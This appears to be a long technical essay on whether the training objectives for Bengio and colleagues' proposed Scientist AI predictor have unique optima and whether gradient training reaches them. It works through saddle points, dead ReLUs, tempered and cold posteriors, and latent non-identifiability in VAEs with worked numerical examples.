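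Designers could remove this freedom by fixing the backward policy, but they would need a reason to choose a particular value of b. A uniform policy makes both arguments equally common, regardless of their quality. It seems better to score each whole chain. If argument u followed by x has a reward of 2, argument v followed by x has a reward of 1, and y still has a reward of 1, the three chains must appear with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The answer x still has probability 0.75, but the rewards now determine how often each argument leads to it. If a model can write words in any order, that order remains free even when whole chains are scored.

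## Does a convex loss guarantee that a neural network reaches the optimum?

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Log loss is convex in the predicted probabilities. For example, if an event has probability 0.8, predictions of 0.5 and 0.9 have expected log losses of 0.693 and 0.545 nats, which average 0.619. The prediction halfway between them, 0.7, has a lower expected loss of 0.526. Log loss is convex for any number of outcomes because each term −p_i ln q_i is convex in q_i.

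Convexity rules out false minima, which are answers that beat all their neighbours without being the best overall. Let p be the true distribution and q any other report with a finite loss. Moving q a fraction t of the way towards p gives a loss of at most

(1 − t) × (loss of q) + t × (loss of p),

which is less than the loss of q. So the loss starts to fall as soon as a wrong report moves towards the truth. An average of log losses over many queries is convex too. If training could adjust each entry in the table of answers directly, it would have nowhere to get stuck.

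A strictly proper loss need not be convex in the reported probabilities. Under the spherical score, the loss is −q_i / √(Σ q_j²), where q is the reported distribution and i is the outcome that occurred. If a binary event has a true probability of 0.8, reports of 0 and 0.2 have expected losses of −0.200 and −0.388, which average −0.294. The report halfway between them, 0.1, has an expected loss of −0.287, but a convex loss could be no higher than the average there.

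Even so, the spherical score has no false minima. For a yes-or-no event, the expected loss of reporting q is the value at p of the tangent to H at q, which is H(q) + (p − q)H′(q). Its slope with respect to q is (p − q)H″(q). Because H is concave, H″ is never positive, so the loss keeps falling as q approaches p from either side. With more than two outcomes, the loss also keeps falling along the straight line from q to p.

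Convexity matters more when a network computes the answer. Networks usually produce log odds z, which the logistic function q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability. Log loss is also convex in z, but the Brier loss is not. If z is −10 and the true probability is 0.8, the slope with respect to z is −0.8 for log loss and −0.00007 for the Brier loss. The Brier loss has no false minimum here, but training would barely change z.

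### Two weights and one answer

Consider the smallest network with two layers. It has two weights, w1 and w2, and always gives the answer

q = 1/(1 + e^(−w1 × w2)).

If the true probability is 0.8, the best prediction is 0.8, and the network outputs it whenever w1 × w2 = ln 4, or about 1.386.

| w1 | w2 | Answer | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.8 | 0.500 |
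| 1.177 | 1.177 | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| −1.177 | −1.177 | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

Only one prediction minimizes the loss, but the weights that produce it form a curve with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The third and fourth rows of the table both have the lowest possible loss, but the loss is higher, at 0.693, at the origin, which is halfway between them, so the loss is not convex in the weights.

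The slope of the loss is (q − 0.8) × w2 with respect to w1, and (q − 0.8) × w1 with respect to w2. Both slopes are zero on the curve, and also at the origin, where the answer is wrong. Close to the origin, the loss is about 0.693 − 0.3 × w1 × w2. Moving both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.003, while moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it by 0.003. The origin is therefore a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

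Gradient descent that starts at the origin never moves. With very small steps, it also converges to the origin from any start where w2 = −w1. A random start almost never lies exactly on that line, but gradient descent from a start close to it can spend a long time near the saddle.

Training from other starting points reaches the curve, and the starting point determines where. Small gradient steps keep w1² − w2² constant, because the change in each weight is proportional to the other weight. Networks that start at (w1, w2) = (2, 0) and (0, 2) end near (2.11, 0.66) and (0.66, 2.11) respectively, and both output 0.8.

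### Symmetries in larger networks

Larger networks have much more of the same kind of freedom. Swapping hidden units within a layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and a layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10^157 orderings.

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a hidden ReLU's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to its input) doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. The same is true for any positive factor, so each hidden unit adds a direction in which the weights can move without affecting the loss.

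These symmetries do no harm, since Bengio and colleagues require a unique optimum only for the answers.

A network can still miss the posterior if it cannot represent it, if the minimum lies at infinity, or if training stops at a poor point.

### When the network can't represent the posterior

A network's design determines which answer tables it can produce. If the posterior isn't one of them, minimizing log loss selects the closest table, though several may be equally close.

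Suppose a query comes with two signals, each on or off, and all four combinations are equally common. The posterior probability of harm is 0.9 if both signals are on, 0.1 if both are off, and 0.5 if they disagree. A network that can use only one signal does equally well with either, predicting 0.7 when that signal is on and 0.3 when it is off. Its loss is 0.611 nats, against 0.509 for the exact posterior. When the signals disagree, the network predicts 0.7 if it uses the signal that is on and 0.3 if it uses the one that is off.

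The two options tie because the family doesn't contain their average. The averaged table, with answers 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, has a loss of 0.567, which is lower than the loss of either option. If a family contains the average of any two of its members, it has at most one best table, because the loss is strictly convex. Families of neural networks usually don't contain all of these averages.

A hidden process could therefore favour either answer at no cost in training, even though the posterior itself is unique.

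A restricted family can still have a unique best member. McNamara, Loper and Regier (2025), in *Globally Convergent Variational Inference*, study networks that return the parameters of a simple distribution, such as the centre and width of a bell curve. They use log loss on simulated examples, as in neural posterior estimation. For bell curves and many other standard families, they prove that the loss is strictly convex in suitably chosen parameters. So at most one function from data to distributions minimizes the loss, even if the true posterior has a different shape.

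### When the minimum lies at infinity

There may also be no best setting. If the posterior probability is 1, the log loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which keeps falling as z grows but never reaches zero. Its slope also shrinks, so if gradient descent adjusts z directly, the loss is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps. Reducing it tenfold then takes about ten times as many steps.

Such posteriors matter for Scientist AI because the data can settle some queries completely. Bengio and colleagues give proven theorems and the outputs of computer code as examples. In their 2026 paper, they keep the trained predictor's answers strictly between 0 and 1 so that losses and gradients stay well behaved, and they treat 0 and 1 as limits that training can approach.

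Weights can also grow to infinity even when every posterior probability is moderate. Suppose the posterior jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when a measurement passes a threshold, and the network can produce only smooth S-shaped curves between those two values. A steeper curve always fits better, so no finite weights minimize the loss.

Neither case is necessarily a serious problem in practice, because the network's answers can come very close to the posterior while the weights keep growing. But a proof that training converges to a minimizer can't assume that one exists.

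### When training stops at a poor point

In its interview with Bengio, 80,000 Hours reported that the plan is to train the predictor with stochastic gradient descent. This method follows the local slope of the loss, so it could stop at a false minimum in the weights even though the loss has no false minima as a function of the predictor's answers. Kawaguchi (2016) points out in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that training even a very simple network is NP-hard in the worst case. Useful guarantees therefore have to rely on special features of the network or the data.

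Kawaguchi proved such a guarantee for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix of weights after another. With squared error and mild conditions on the data, every local minimum is a global minimum, and every other point where the slope is zero is a saddle. This holds for any depth and width. The proof settled a conjecture from 1989. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) gives a simpler proof, part of which applies to some other losses.

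Depth makes some saddles harder to leave. Kawaguchi showed that with one hidden layer, the loss curves downwards in at least one direction at every saddle. Deeper networks have some saddles with no downward curvature in any direction. Adding a third weight to the small network shows why. Near the origin, the loss becomes about 0.693 − 0.3 × w1 × w2 × w3, so moving all three weights from 0 to 0.1 lowers it by only 0.0003.

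A linear network can compute only linear functions, however deep it is. Kawaguchi extended the result to ReLU networks, but only by assuming that the input doesn't affect which units are active, although in a real network it does.

Without that assumption, false minima exist. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied networks that add up the outputs of k ReLUs. Another network of the same form generated the training targets, so zero loss was possible. They proved, with computer assistance, that false minima can occur for every k from 6 to 20. In experiments, training often ended in a false minimum, and this happened more often in larger networks.

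Safran and Shamir also found that false minima became much rarer when the trained network had slightly more units than the target network. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) partly explains this by proving that, for several infinite families of symmetric false minima, adding two units turns them all into saddles without creating new false minima. The added weights create directions in which the loss decreases, which the smaller network lacked. For one family, one extra unit is enough.

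### Very wide networks

McNamara and colleagues prove a stronger result for two-layer ReLU networks as their width goes to infinity. A gradient step that improves the output for one input also changes the outputs for other inputs. The pattern of these effects shifts during training in an ordinary network but stays fixed in the infinite-width limit. In that limit, training behaves much like adjusting the outputs directly, and the loss is convex in those outputs.

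For any margin ε, there is a training time after which the loss of a sufficiently wide network is within ε of the lowest loss achievable by any function with outputs in the chosen family, such as bell curves. The proof assumes that a function with this lowest loss exists and is regular enough, which excludes minima at infinity. It also uses the exact average loss instead of the average over a finite sample, and doesn't give the required width.

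Their experiments suggest that ordinary networks can behave similarly. In one, a network had to infer the centres of five clusters of data points in the right order. Every order fit the data equally well, and only the prior favoured the correct one. Training with log loss on simulated examples found the correct order in all 100 runs, while variational inference with the reverse KL divergence found it in only 2 or 3. Both objectives are convex in the predicted distribution and, over all possible distributions, have the posterior as their unique minimizer. The difference appeared only when a network had to find a bell curve that approximated the posterior.

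By contrast, *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) proves that for any fully connected network with ReLUs or similar units, there is a positive probability that training never approaches the lowest population risk available to that network. This holds for standard gradient descent and for popular variants such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The only exception is a task where the best answer is the same for every input.

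The cause is dead units, which output zero for every possible input. Small changes to the weights entering such a unit have no effect, so the gradient for those weights is zero and training does not change them. If a whole layer is dead, no information about the input reaches the later layers. In the two-coin simulation, such a network could do no better than answer one half every time.

The probability of this depends on the network's shape. A layer is certainly dead if its inputs come from other ReLUs and all its incoming weights and biases are negative. For two neighbouring layers of l units each, this happens with probability 2^(−l(l+1)) under symmetric random initialization. With two units per layer, that is 1 in 64, so a network with 64 such layers has at least a 63% chance of containing a dead one. With ten units per layer, it is less than 1 in 10^33. Do and colleagues prove that the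 probability of failure approaches one for networks that are extremely deep relative to their width, but practical networks don't have that shape.

Do and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that wide networks almost never reach their exact optimum if they can't represent the target exactly. This is compatible with the theorem of McNamara and colleagues, because a very wide network is almost certain to start with a few dead units. These leave it slightly smaller than designed, but the resulting increase in loss can be tiny.

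The training method can fail to reach the optimum even if the loss is convex in the weights. Do and colleagues cite a proof that Adam may settle at a suboptimal point on a convex objective when its gradient estimates violate certain conditions. They also cite a result that some methods, including Adam, never settle at any point if their step sizes don't shrink.

### Destination and arrival

Premise 5 of the safety argument is that the objective has a unique global minimizer, which identifies the answers a system would give if training fully succeeded. Premise 6 is that training reaches those answers or comes close. Premise 6 doesn't follow from premise 5, because the network with two weights has a unique best answer that training never finds if it starts at the origin.

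In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues don't always distinguish between a loss having a unique optimum and training reaching it. In a proof about statements whose truth the data determine, they go directly from the posterior being the only zero-loss target to the predictor approaching it with enough computation. That step needs the separate assumption of convergence that they make elsewhere in the paper. In their 2025 paper, they warned that training might miss a good theory, and that only trying every theory could rule this out. They suggested supplying the system with all existing scientific theories as hypotheses, so that it would at least not miss one that people had already proposed.

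If an objective's lowest possible value is known to be zero, a loss that levels off above zero shows that the system hasn't reached the optimum. The loss alone doesn't show whether the network is too small or training is stuck. Where researchers know the exact posterior, they can directly measure how far the network's output is from it, as Feder and Urbanke did. Nobody could compute the exact posterior for a Scientist AI, so evidence that it had reached the optimum would have to come from its loss, from queries with known answers, and from smaller problems that people can solve exactly.

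## Which changes to the objective move the optimum away from the posterior?

The two-weight network could miss the posterior even though the posterior minimized its loss. Changing the loss can cause a different kind of error by moving the optimum, so that even a perfectly trained network gives answers that differ from the posterior. Many common changes do this, and most of them leave the optimum unique.

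### Class weights, label smoothing and entropy bonuses

Suppose an event has a posterior probability of 0.7, and training counts the loss double whenever the event occurs. The expected log loss of reporting q is then

−2 × 0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 1.4/1.7 = 0.82. In general, a weight w_i on outcome i moves the best report to probabilities proportional to w_i p_i. This is true for every strictly proper rule, because the weighted loss is a constant times the ordinary expected loss under those new probabilities. Engineers often use such weights to stop a classifier from neglecting a rare class.

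Weighting some queries more than others leaves the posterior as the optimum. Doubling the loss on a query, whatever the outcome, doesn't change the best answer to that query. The minimum share of training that Bengio and colleagues reserve for safety queries is a weight of this kind.

Label smoothing replaces each training label with a less certain one. With K possible answers, it moves a share ε of the label's probability from the correct answer to a uniform distribution over all K. Averaged over the examples, the target for answer i becomes

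(1 − ε) p_i + ε/K,

a mixture of the posterior and the uniform distribution. For a yes-or-no question and ε = 0.1, a posterior of 0.8 becomes 0.77. The best answer is never below 0.05 or above 0.95, even for a proven theorem. Someone who knows ε can recover the posterior by subtracting ε/K and dividing by 1 − ε, but only if the network is very accurate. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, a small error adds about fifty times less to the loss than it would without smoothing.

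An entropy bonus rewards a predictor for spreading its probability out. If training subtracts β times the entropy of the report from the log loss, the best report q for a yes-or-no event with probability p satisfies

p = q + β q(1 − q) ln(q/(1 − q)).

With β = 1, the best report for a posterior of 0.8 is about 0.655. It is unique because the log loss and the negative entropy are both convex.

### Tempering

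Variational inference fits a distribution q directly to the scores R(θ), the prior times the likelihood of each hypothesis. Its objective can include a temperature T:

F_T(q) = −Σ q(θ) ln R(θ) − T × H(q).

At T = 1, this is the reverse KL divergence from q to the posterior, plus a constant. At any other positive temperature, rearranging gives

F_T(q) = T × KL(q‖p_T) + constant,

where p_T(θ) is proportional to R(θ)^(1/T). The divergence is zero only at q = p_T, so p_T is the unique minimizer. It is the posterior raised to the power 1/T and rescaled to sum to one, known as a tempered posterior.

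A posterior of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. A temperature of one half squares these odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. A temperature of two takes their square root, which gives 2 to 1, or 0.67. Researchers call a posterior cold if its temperature T is below one and warm if it is above one. In this objective, an entropy bonus of β has the same effect as a temperature of 1 + β, so a bonus of 1 turns 0.8 into 0.67. Under log loss, the same bonus turns 0.8 into 0.655.

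The result also depends on whether one tempers the posterior or the prediction. In the two-coin example, the posterior probability of the biased coin after two heads is 0.719. Tempering the posterior at T = ½ raises this to 0.868, and the predicted probability of a third head rises from 0.716 to 0.760. Tempering the prediction instead would raise the probability of a third head to 0.864.

Tempering answers one by one can also make them inconsistent. If exactly one of three equally likely events must happen, tempering each yes-or-no answer at T = ½ lowers the probability of yes from ⅓ to 0.2, so the three probabilities sum to 0.6, which no prior can produce. Tempering the distribution over hypotheses and then averaging their predictions keeps the answers consistent.

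### Tempering the likelihood alone

A designer can temper the whole posterior or only the likelihood. On the morning with the wet lawn, the prior odds of rain were 1 to 3 and the wet grass multiplied them by 9. The two kinds of tempering give these probabilities of rain:

| Temperature | Whole posterior | Likelihood only |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Approaching infinity | 0.50 | 0.25 |

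Tempering the likelihood at T = ½ has the same effect as treating the wet lawn as two independent observations. At very high temperatures, the wet lawn has almost no effect and the result is close to the prior. Tempering the whole posterior at those temperatures removes almost all of the prior's influence too.

Variational training usually minimizes the expected log loss on the data plus KL(q‖prior), but many researchers multiply the KL term by a factor λ, which tempers the likelihood. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) shows that the unique minimizer over all distributions is then proportional to the prior times the likelihood to the power 1/λ. At λ = 1/10, for example, each observation counts ten times. The paper lists published systems with λ between 1/2 and 1/100,000.

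The two kinds of tempering sometimes have the same effect. Raising a bell-curve prior to the power 1/T gives another bell curve with T times the variance. Researchers who try many prior widths therefore have much the same options with either kind, as Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*. *BCT* (2026) shows that temperature scaling in flow language models, which divides the network's log scores by T, raises both the prior and the likelihood to the power 1/T.

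A tempered posterior can be the exact posterior of a different model. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) gives the example of Gaussian noise, where tempering the likelihood at temperature T is equivalent to multiplying the assumed noise variance by T.

### Penalties on weights

Many training runs add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared network weights. Take the network that answers q = 1/(1 + e^(−w1 × w2)), with a true probability of 0.8, and add 0.05 × (w1² + w2²) to its expected log loss. For a given product w1 × w2, the penalty is smallest when the two weights have the same size, and it then equals 0.1 times the size of the product. For positive products, the slope of the total loss with respect to the product is

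q − 0.8 + 0.1,

which is zero at q = 0.7. Only two settings reach this minimum, with both weights at 0.92 or both at −0.92. Without the penalty, a whole curve of settings gave the best answer. The penalty thus removes most of the freedom in the parameters, but it also moves the answer from 0.8 to 0.7. If it were three times as strong, the minimum would be at the origin, where the answer is one half.

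In ordinary training on a fixed dataset, a weight penalty can represent a prior over the weights. Minimizing the objective then gives the most probable weight setting, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, whose predictions generally differ from the posterior average. When a network is trained on simulated examples, they already reflect the prior over hypotheses, so a weight penalty adds a separate preference for answers that small weights can produce.

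### The limit of zero temperature

Suppose three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. At T = ½ these probabilities become 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. At T = 0.1 the third falls to 0.0005. As T approaches zero, the first two each approach ½.

When T is exactly zero, the entropy term disappears from F_T and only the average log score remains. Every division of probability between the two leading hypotheses then gives the same minimum value. Maximization therefore leaves this division undetermined, as maximum likelihood does when two equally good theories disagree about whether an action is harmful.

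For small positive temperatures, the optimum is unique, but some departures from it barely raise the objective. The excess over the minimum is T × KL(q‖p_T). Putting all the probability on the first hypothesis raises the objective by 0.92 nats at T = 1 but by only 0.007 at T = 0.01. Putting it all on the third raises the objective by about 0.70 even at T = 0.01. Training at that temperature therefore penalizes bad hypotheses strongly but barely penalizes an arbitrary choice between good ones.

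### The cold posterior effect

If the data come from the assumed prior and likelihood, no temperature gives better predictions on average than T = 1. Wenzel and colleagues tested whether this holds for Bayesian neural networks. In these models, each hypothesis is one setting of the network's weights, and the prediction averages over many settings in proportion to their posterior probability.

They used two standard tasks. In one, a ResNet-20 network learned to sort small photographs into ten classes from 50,000 examples in the CIFAR-10 dataset. In the other, a network classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. To sample from the posterior, they ran gradient descent with added noise, which made the weights move among plausible settings, and saved the network at regular intervals. For the photographs, they averaged the predictions of 27 saved networks.

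At T = 1, the average classified 88.2% of the test photographs correctly, while a single ordinarily trained network reached 92.2%. Cooling the posterior to T below 0.1 greatly improved accuracy and log loss. Even at T = 0.0001, the average did better than the single network and the average at T = 1. On the film reviews, accuracy was 82.0% at T = 1, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also improved the Brier score and calibration on both tasks.

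Wenzel and colleagues then looked for faults in their sampling. On artificial data drawn from the prior and model, T = 1 was best, as theory requires, and their results agreed closely with those of a more exact method. They also estimated by extrapolation that averaging over more networks would not have closed the gap. They suspected the prior, which drew each weight independently from a bell curve. A typical network drawn from this prior assigned almost all the photographs to the same few classes. However, changing the width of the bell curve didn't remove the effect.

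### Competing explanations

**Data augmentation.** Wenzel and colleagues had trained on randomly flipped and shifted photographs, a common practice that has no simple counterpart in Bayes' rule. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran the same code with and without the flips and shifts. The table gives test accuracy for two ways of normalizing the signals inside the network.

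| Normalization | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Using a sampler that required far more computation and ran on 512 specialized chips, Izmailov and colleagues found that the posterior at T = 1 beat ordinary training on both tasks. Cooling helped only with augmentation. This makes some sense, because altered copies add information, and a posterior that counts each photograph only once may be too wide. But augmentation can't explain the original result on film reviews, where Wenzel and colleagues didn't use it. Izmailov and colleagues got 85.5% on that task at T = 1 with the original code and its default settings, so part of the gap may have come from how the sampler was set up.

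**Curated labels.** Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2020 that cold posteriors correct for the way people build datasets. Suppose several labellers classify each image, and the dataset keeps only the images on which they all agree. If each labeller would say "cat" with probability 0.8 and "dog" otherwise, three of them agree on "cat" with probability 0.512 and on "dog" with probability 0.008, so 98% of their agreements are on "cat". The correct likelihood is roughly the ordinary one raised to the power of the number of labellers, which is equivalent to using a cold temperature.

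Noci and colleagues tested whether curation explains the cold posterior effect, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Both datasets are curated, but T = 1 was close to optimal without augmentation. When they used trained networks to simulate the labellers, a cold posterior effect appeared only if they curated the test images as well as the training images. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), Aitchison's own paper had already shown that curation can explain only part of the effect.

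**Poor priors.** Because the prior matters more when there is less data, Noci and colleagues trained on random subsets of SVHN, from 32,768 images down to 4,096, without augmentation. Cooling helped more on the smaller subsets. It also helped on an artificial problem with two clusters of points, where the best boundary is a straight line and the cold posterior seemed to favour simpler boundaries. Noci and colleagues doubt that the effect has a single cause, since augmentation, simulated curation and small datasets can each produce it.

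*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a wrong prior or likelihood makes cooling useful only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data less closely than it should. The thesis also argues that a cold posterior is an exact posterior for another prior and likelihood, so tuning T amounts to choosing a better model. Wenzel and colleagues had rejected an earlier argument of this kind, which changed only the likelihood.

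Cooling can also correct for the error introduced by approximating the posterior with a restricted family of distributions. A common variational method uses a bell curve that treats all weights as independent. For models with bell-curve posteriors, *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) finds that fitting this curve to a suitably cold posterior recovers the predictions of the exact posterior at T = 1, so the altered objective brings the answers closer to Bayes' rule. Cooling can also improve predictions when there is no approximation error. Noci and colleagues cite work from 2020 that found this in a regression problem with an exact formula for the posterior, when the model overestimated the noise.

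*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) judged that nobody had completely explained the cold posterior effect. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures in a Bayesian reinforcement learning system on simplified Atari games, with 50 runs each, and colder posteriors still clearly did better. The paper also cites a proof that tempering doesn't affect predictions under certain conditions, including a large sample. The 2026 papers on variational methods study particular approximations, where the best temperature depends on both the approximation and the model. The evidence supports several causes, none of which contradicts the theorem that T = 1 is best when the model is right.

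### Departing from Bayes' rule on purpose

Some statisticians consider Bayes' rule the wrong target when the model is wrong. Suppose two neighbours report that the lawn is wet, but the second is only repeating the first. A model that treats the reports as independent multiplies the odds of rain by 9 twice and gives a probability of 0.96. Tempering its likelihood at T = 2 gives the correct probability of 0.75.

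Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker gave a general version of this idea in 2016. Their update doesn't need a likelihood, only a loss ℓ(θ, x) that measures how badly hypothesis θ does on observation x. The updated distribution is proportional to

prior(θ) × exp(−η Σ ℓ(θ, x_i)),

where η sets how much the data count. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case with log loss and η = 1, and other values of η temper the likelihood at T = 1/η. The rule is coherent in the sense that processing the data in two batches gives the same result as processing them all at once. It also has a unique optimum, because the updated distribution is the only minimizer of η times the expected total loss plus KL(q‖prior).

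In 2022, Jeremias Knoblauch, Jack Jewson and Theodoros Damoulas argued that Bayes' rule assumes a well-chosen prior, a correct likelihood and unlimited computing power, and that large models usually violate all three assumptions. They therefore let the designer choose the loss, the measure of distance from the prior and the family of permitted distributions. For instance, a loss that grows slowly for extreme observations stops a few corrupted records from dominating the result.

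These choices are difficult because whether to lower or raise the temperature depends on how the model is wrong, which its designers may not know. The cold posterior literature recommends temperatures below one, while Noci and colleagues describe an older line of work, including a method called SafeBayes, that uses temperatures above one. In that work's standard example, the model wrongly assumes that all observations are equally noisy, and the ordinary posterior overfits.

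### A different target

An objective that moves the minimum away from P_n fails the formal requirement of Bengio and colleagues, even if the new minimum is unique. A unique minimum still prevents a hidden process from choosing answers freely, since any departure from it increases the loss. But the optimum itself can be unsafe. At T = ½, a query with a posterior probability of harm of 0.15 gets the answer 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.1, the answer to every query with a posterior between 0.1 and about 0.19 would be below 0.05, which violates epistemic caution. More training would bring the predictor closer to these wrong answers.

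A designer could instead find a prior and likelihood that produce a tempered posterior, and make that posterior the new P_n. The objective would then meet the requirement again. The experiments on Bayesian neural networks don't show that Scientist AI needs such a change, since they concern posteriors over network weights. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues distinguished their proposal from that work by explaining that they want a single network that generates causal theories, with a posterior over the theories. The experiments do show that an exact posterior can predict poorly if its prior or likelihood is bad, and this could also happen with a posterior over theories.

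The 2025 paper also links unequal class weights to agency. Bengio and colleagues write that a classifier trained with ordinary log loss is not goal-directed, but that one with double weight on a class "does have a preference". A designer might want this preference and double the weight on harm to make a guardrail more cautious. Lowering the threshold for blocking actions has the same effect at the optimum. If the weight on harm is doubled, blocking when the predictor's answer exceeds 0.18 is the same as blocking when the posterior exceeds 0.1. Lowering the threshold instead keeps the optimal answer equal to the posterior and lets people inspect the choice.

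Bengio and colleagues also propose using temperature. While answering a query, a Scientist AI could search for short explanations that reduce its uncertainty, and they note that changing a GFlowNet's temperature can turn it from a sampler into an approximate optimizer. This search does not have to change the objective for the predictor's probabilities. At a very low temperature, however, the sampler's objective hardly constrains which of several equally good explanations it produces, and people may read that explanation.

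## Is the answer still unique when the world model is learned at the same time?

So far, the model that defines the posterior has come from outside the training process. It was the simulator in neural posterior estimation and the reward for a GFlowNet. A system that learns how the world works from data must learn this model too. Each model has its own posterior, so a unique posterior for each model no longer guarantees a unique answer overall.

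The variational autoencoder (VAE) is a standard method for learning both together. It treats each observation x as the result of latent variables z, which nobody observes. The model consists of a prior p(z) and a network called the decoder, which gives p(x | z). A separate inference network returns q(z | x), its estimate of the posterior over the latents. Training adjusts the model and the inference network to raise the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

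ELBO(x) = E_q[ln p(x, z) − ln q(z | x)].

Since p(x, z) = p(x) p(z | x), this is the same as

ELBO(x) = ln p(x) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)).

The log-likelihood ln p(x) depends on how well the model predicts the data, and the KL term on how far the inference network is from that model's posterior. Let p* be the true distribution of the data. Minus the ELBO, averaged over p*, is the loss:

H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p) + average of KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)).

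Only the exact posterior minimizes the loss when the model is fixed. But if the model is also trained, every model that reproduces the data distribution reaches the same minimum, as long as the inference network returns that model's posterior.

### Four models of a wet lawn

Suppose the records show only that the lawn is wet on 30% of mornings, and a model explains this with one latent variable labelled "rain". Here are four possibilities:

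| Prior probability of "rain" | Wet lawn if "rain" | Wet lawn if no "rain" | Wet lawn overall | "Rain" given a wet lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

With an exact inference network, all four models have a loss of 0.611 nats, the lowest possible. They make the same prediction about the lawn but differ on the rain. In the third model, the variable labelled "rain" behaves like dry weather.

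In the fourth model, the lawn doesn't depend on the latent, so the inference network returns the prior. Researchers call this posterior collapse. Training can favor it when the inference network can represent only simple distributions, because the KL term then adds to the loss of any model with a complicated posterior. A collapsed model avoids this penalty, so a decoder that can fit the data without the latents may learn to ignore them.

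### Rotating the latents

Richer data rule out many models, but some ambiguities remain however much data there is. Suppose a network learns from pictures of a disc, where z1 sets the disc's position and z2 its brightness. Both latents follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

a = (z1 + z2)/√2, b = (z2 − z1)/√2.

The new latents a and b also follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, so the prior is unchanged. A new decoder can undo the rotation in its first step, by computing

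z1 = (a − b)/√2, z2 = (a + b)/√2,

and then proceed exactly as the old one did. It assigns the same probability to every picture, so the log-likelihood is the same. If the inference network rotates its answers too, the ELBO is the same.

But the latents now mean something else. For a disc with z1 = 1 and z2 = 1, the new latents are a = 1.41 and b = 0, so the first latent is above 1.2 in the new system but not in the old one. Raising the first latent by 1 used to only move the disc, but now it moves the disc by 0.71 and brightens it by 0.71. Any other rotation angle works equally well, so there are infinitely many optimal pairs of model and inference network.

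This freedom changes the answers about the latents but not the answers about the data, whereas the symmetries of network weights changed neither. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, conclude that in an ordinary VAE the learned distribution of the data is meaningful, but the learned prior and posterior over latents generally are not.

A rotation preserves the distances between latent points, so there can still be a fixed answer to which two discs lie closest together in latent space. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) cites work by Syrota and colleagues on relations that are identifiable in this way even when the individual latents are not.

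### How general the problem is

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering separate sources from mixtures, such as two voices from two microphones that each pick up both. If the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, the recordings determine the sources up to their order and scale. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that this uniqueness is lost when the mixing is nonlinear. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) restates their result that, without further assumptions, infinitely many solutions have independent components.

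One such solution replaces each value of the first recording with its percentile, and each value of the second with its percentile among all moments when the first recording had the same value. The second percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever the first one is, so the two are independent. But the first percentile still mixes both voices, because the first recording did. Swapping the two recordings and repeating the procedure gives another independent pair.

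Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about disentanglement, the aim of giving each real factor, such as position or colour, its own latent. For any prior with two or more independent continuous latents, infinitely many transformations of the latents preserve their joint distribution but make every new latent depend on every old one. This holds even for uniform priors, which lack the Gaussian's rotational symmetry.

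The theorem covers arbitrary models, so real data and practical networks might still have enough structure to favour the right latents. Locatello and colleagues tested this with six variants of the VAE on seven sets of images with known factors. For each variant and image set, they tried six settings with 50 random seeds each, training more than 12,000 networks in total. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The objective and its setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

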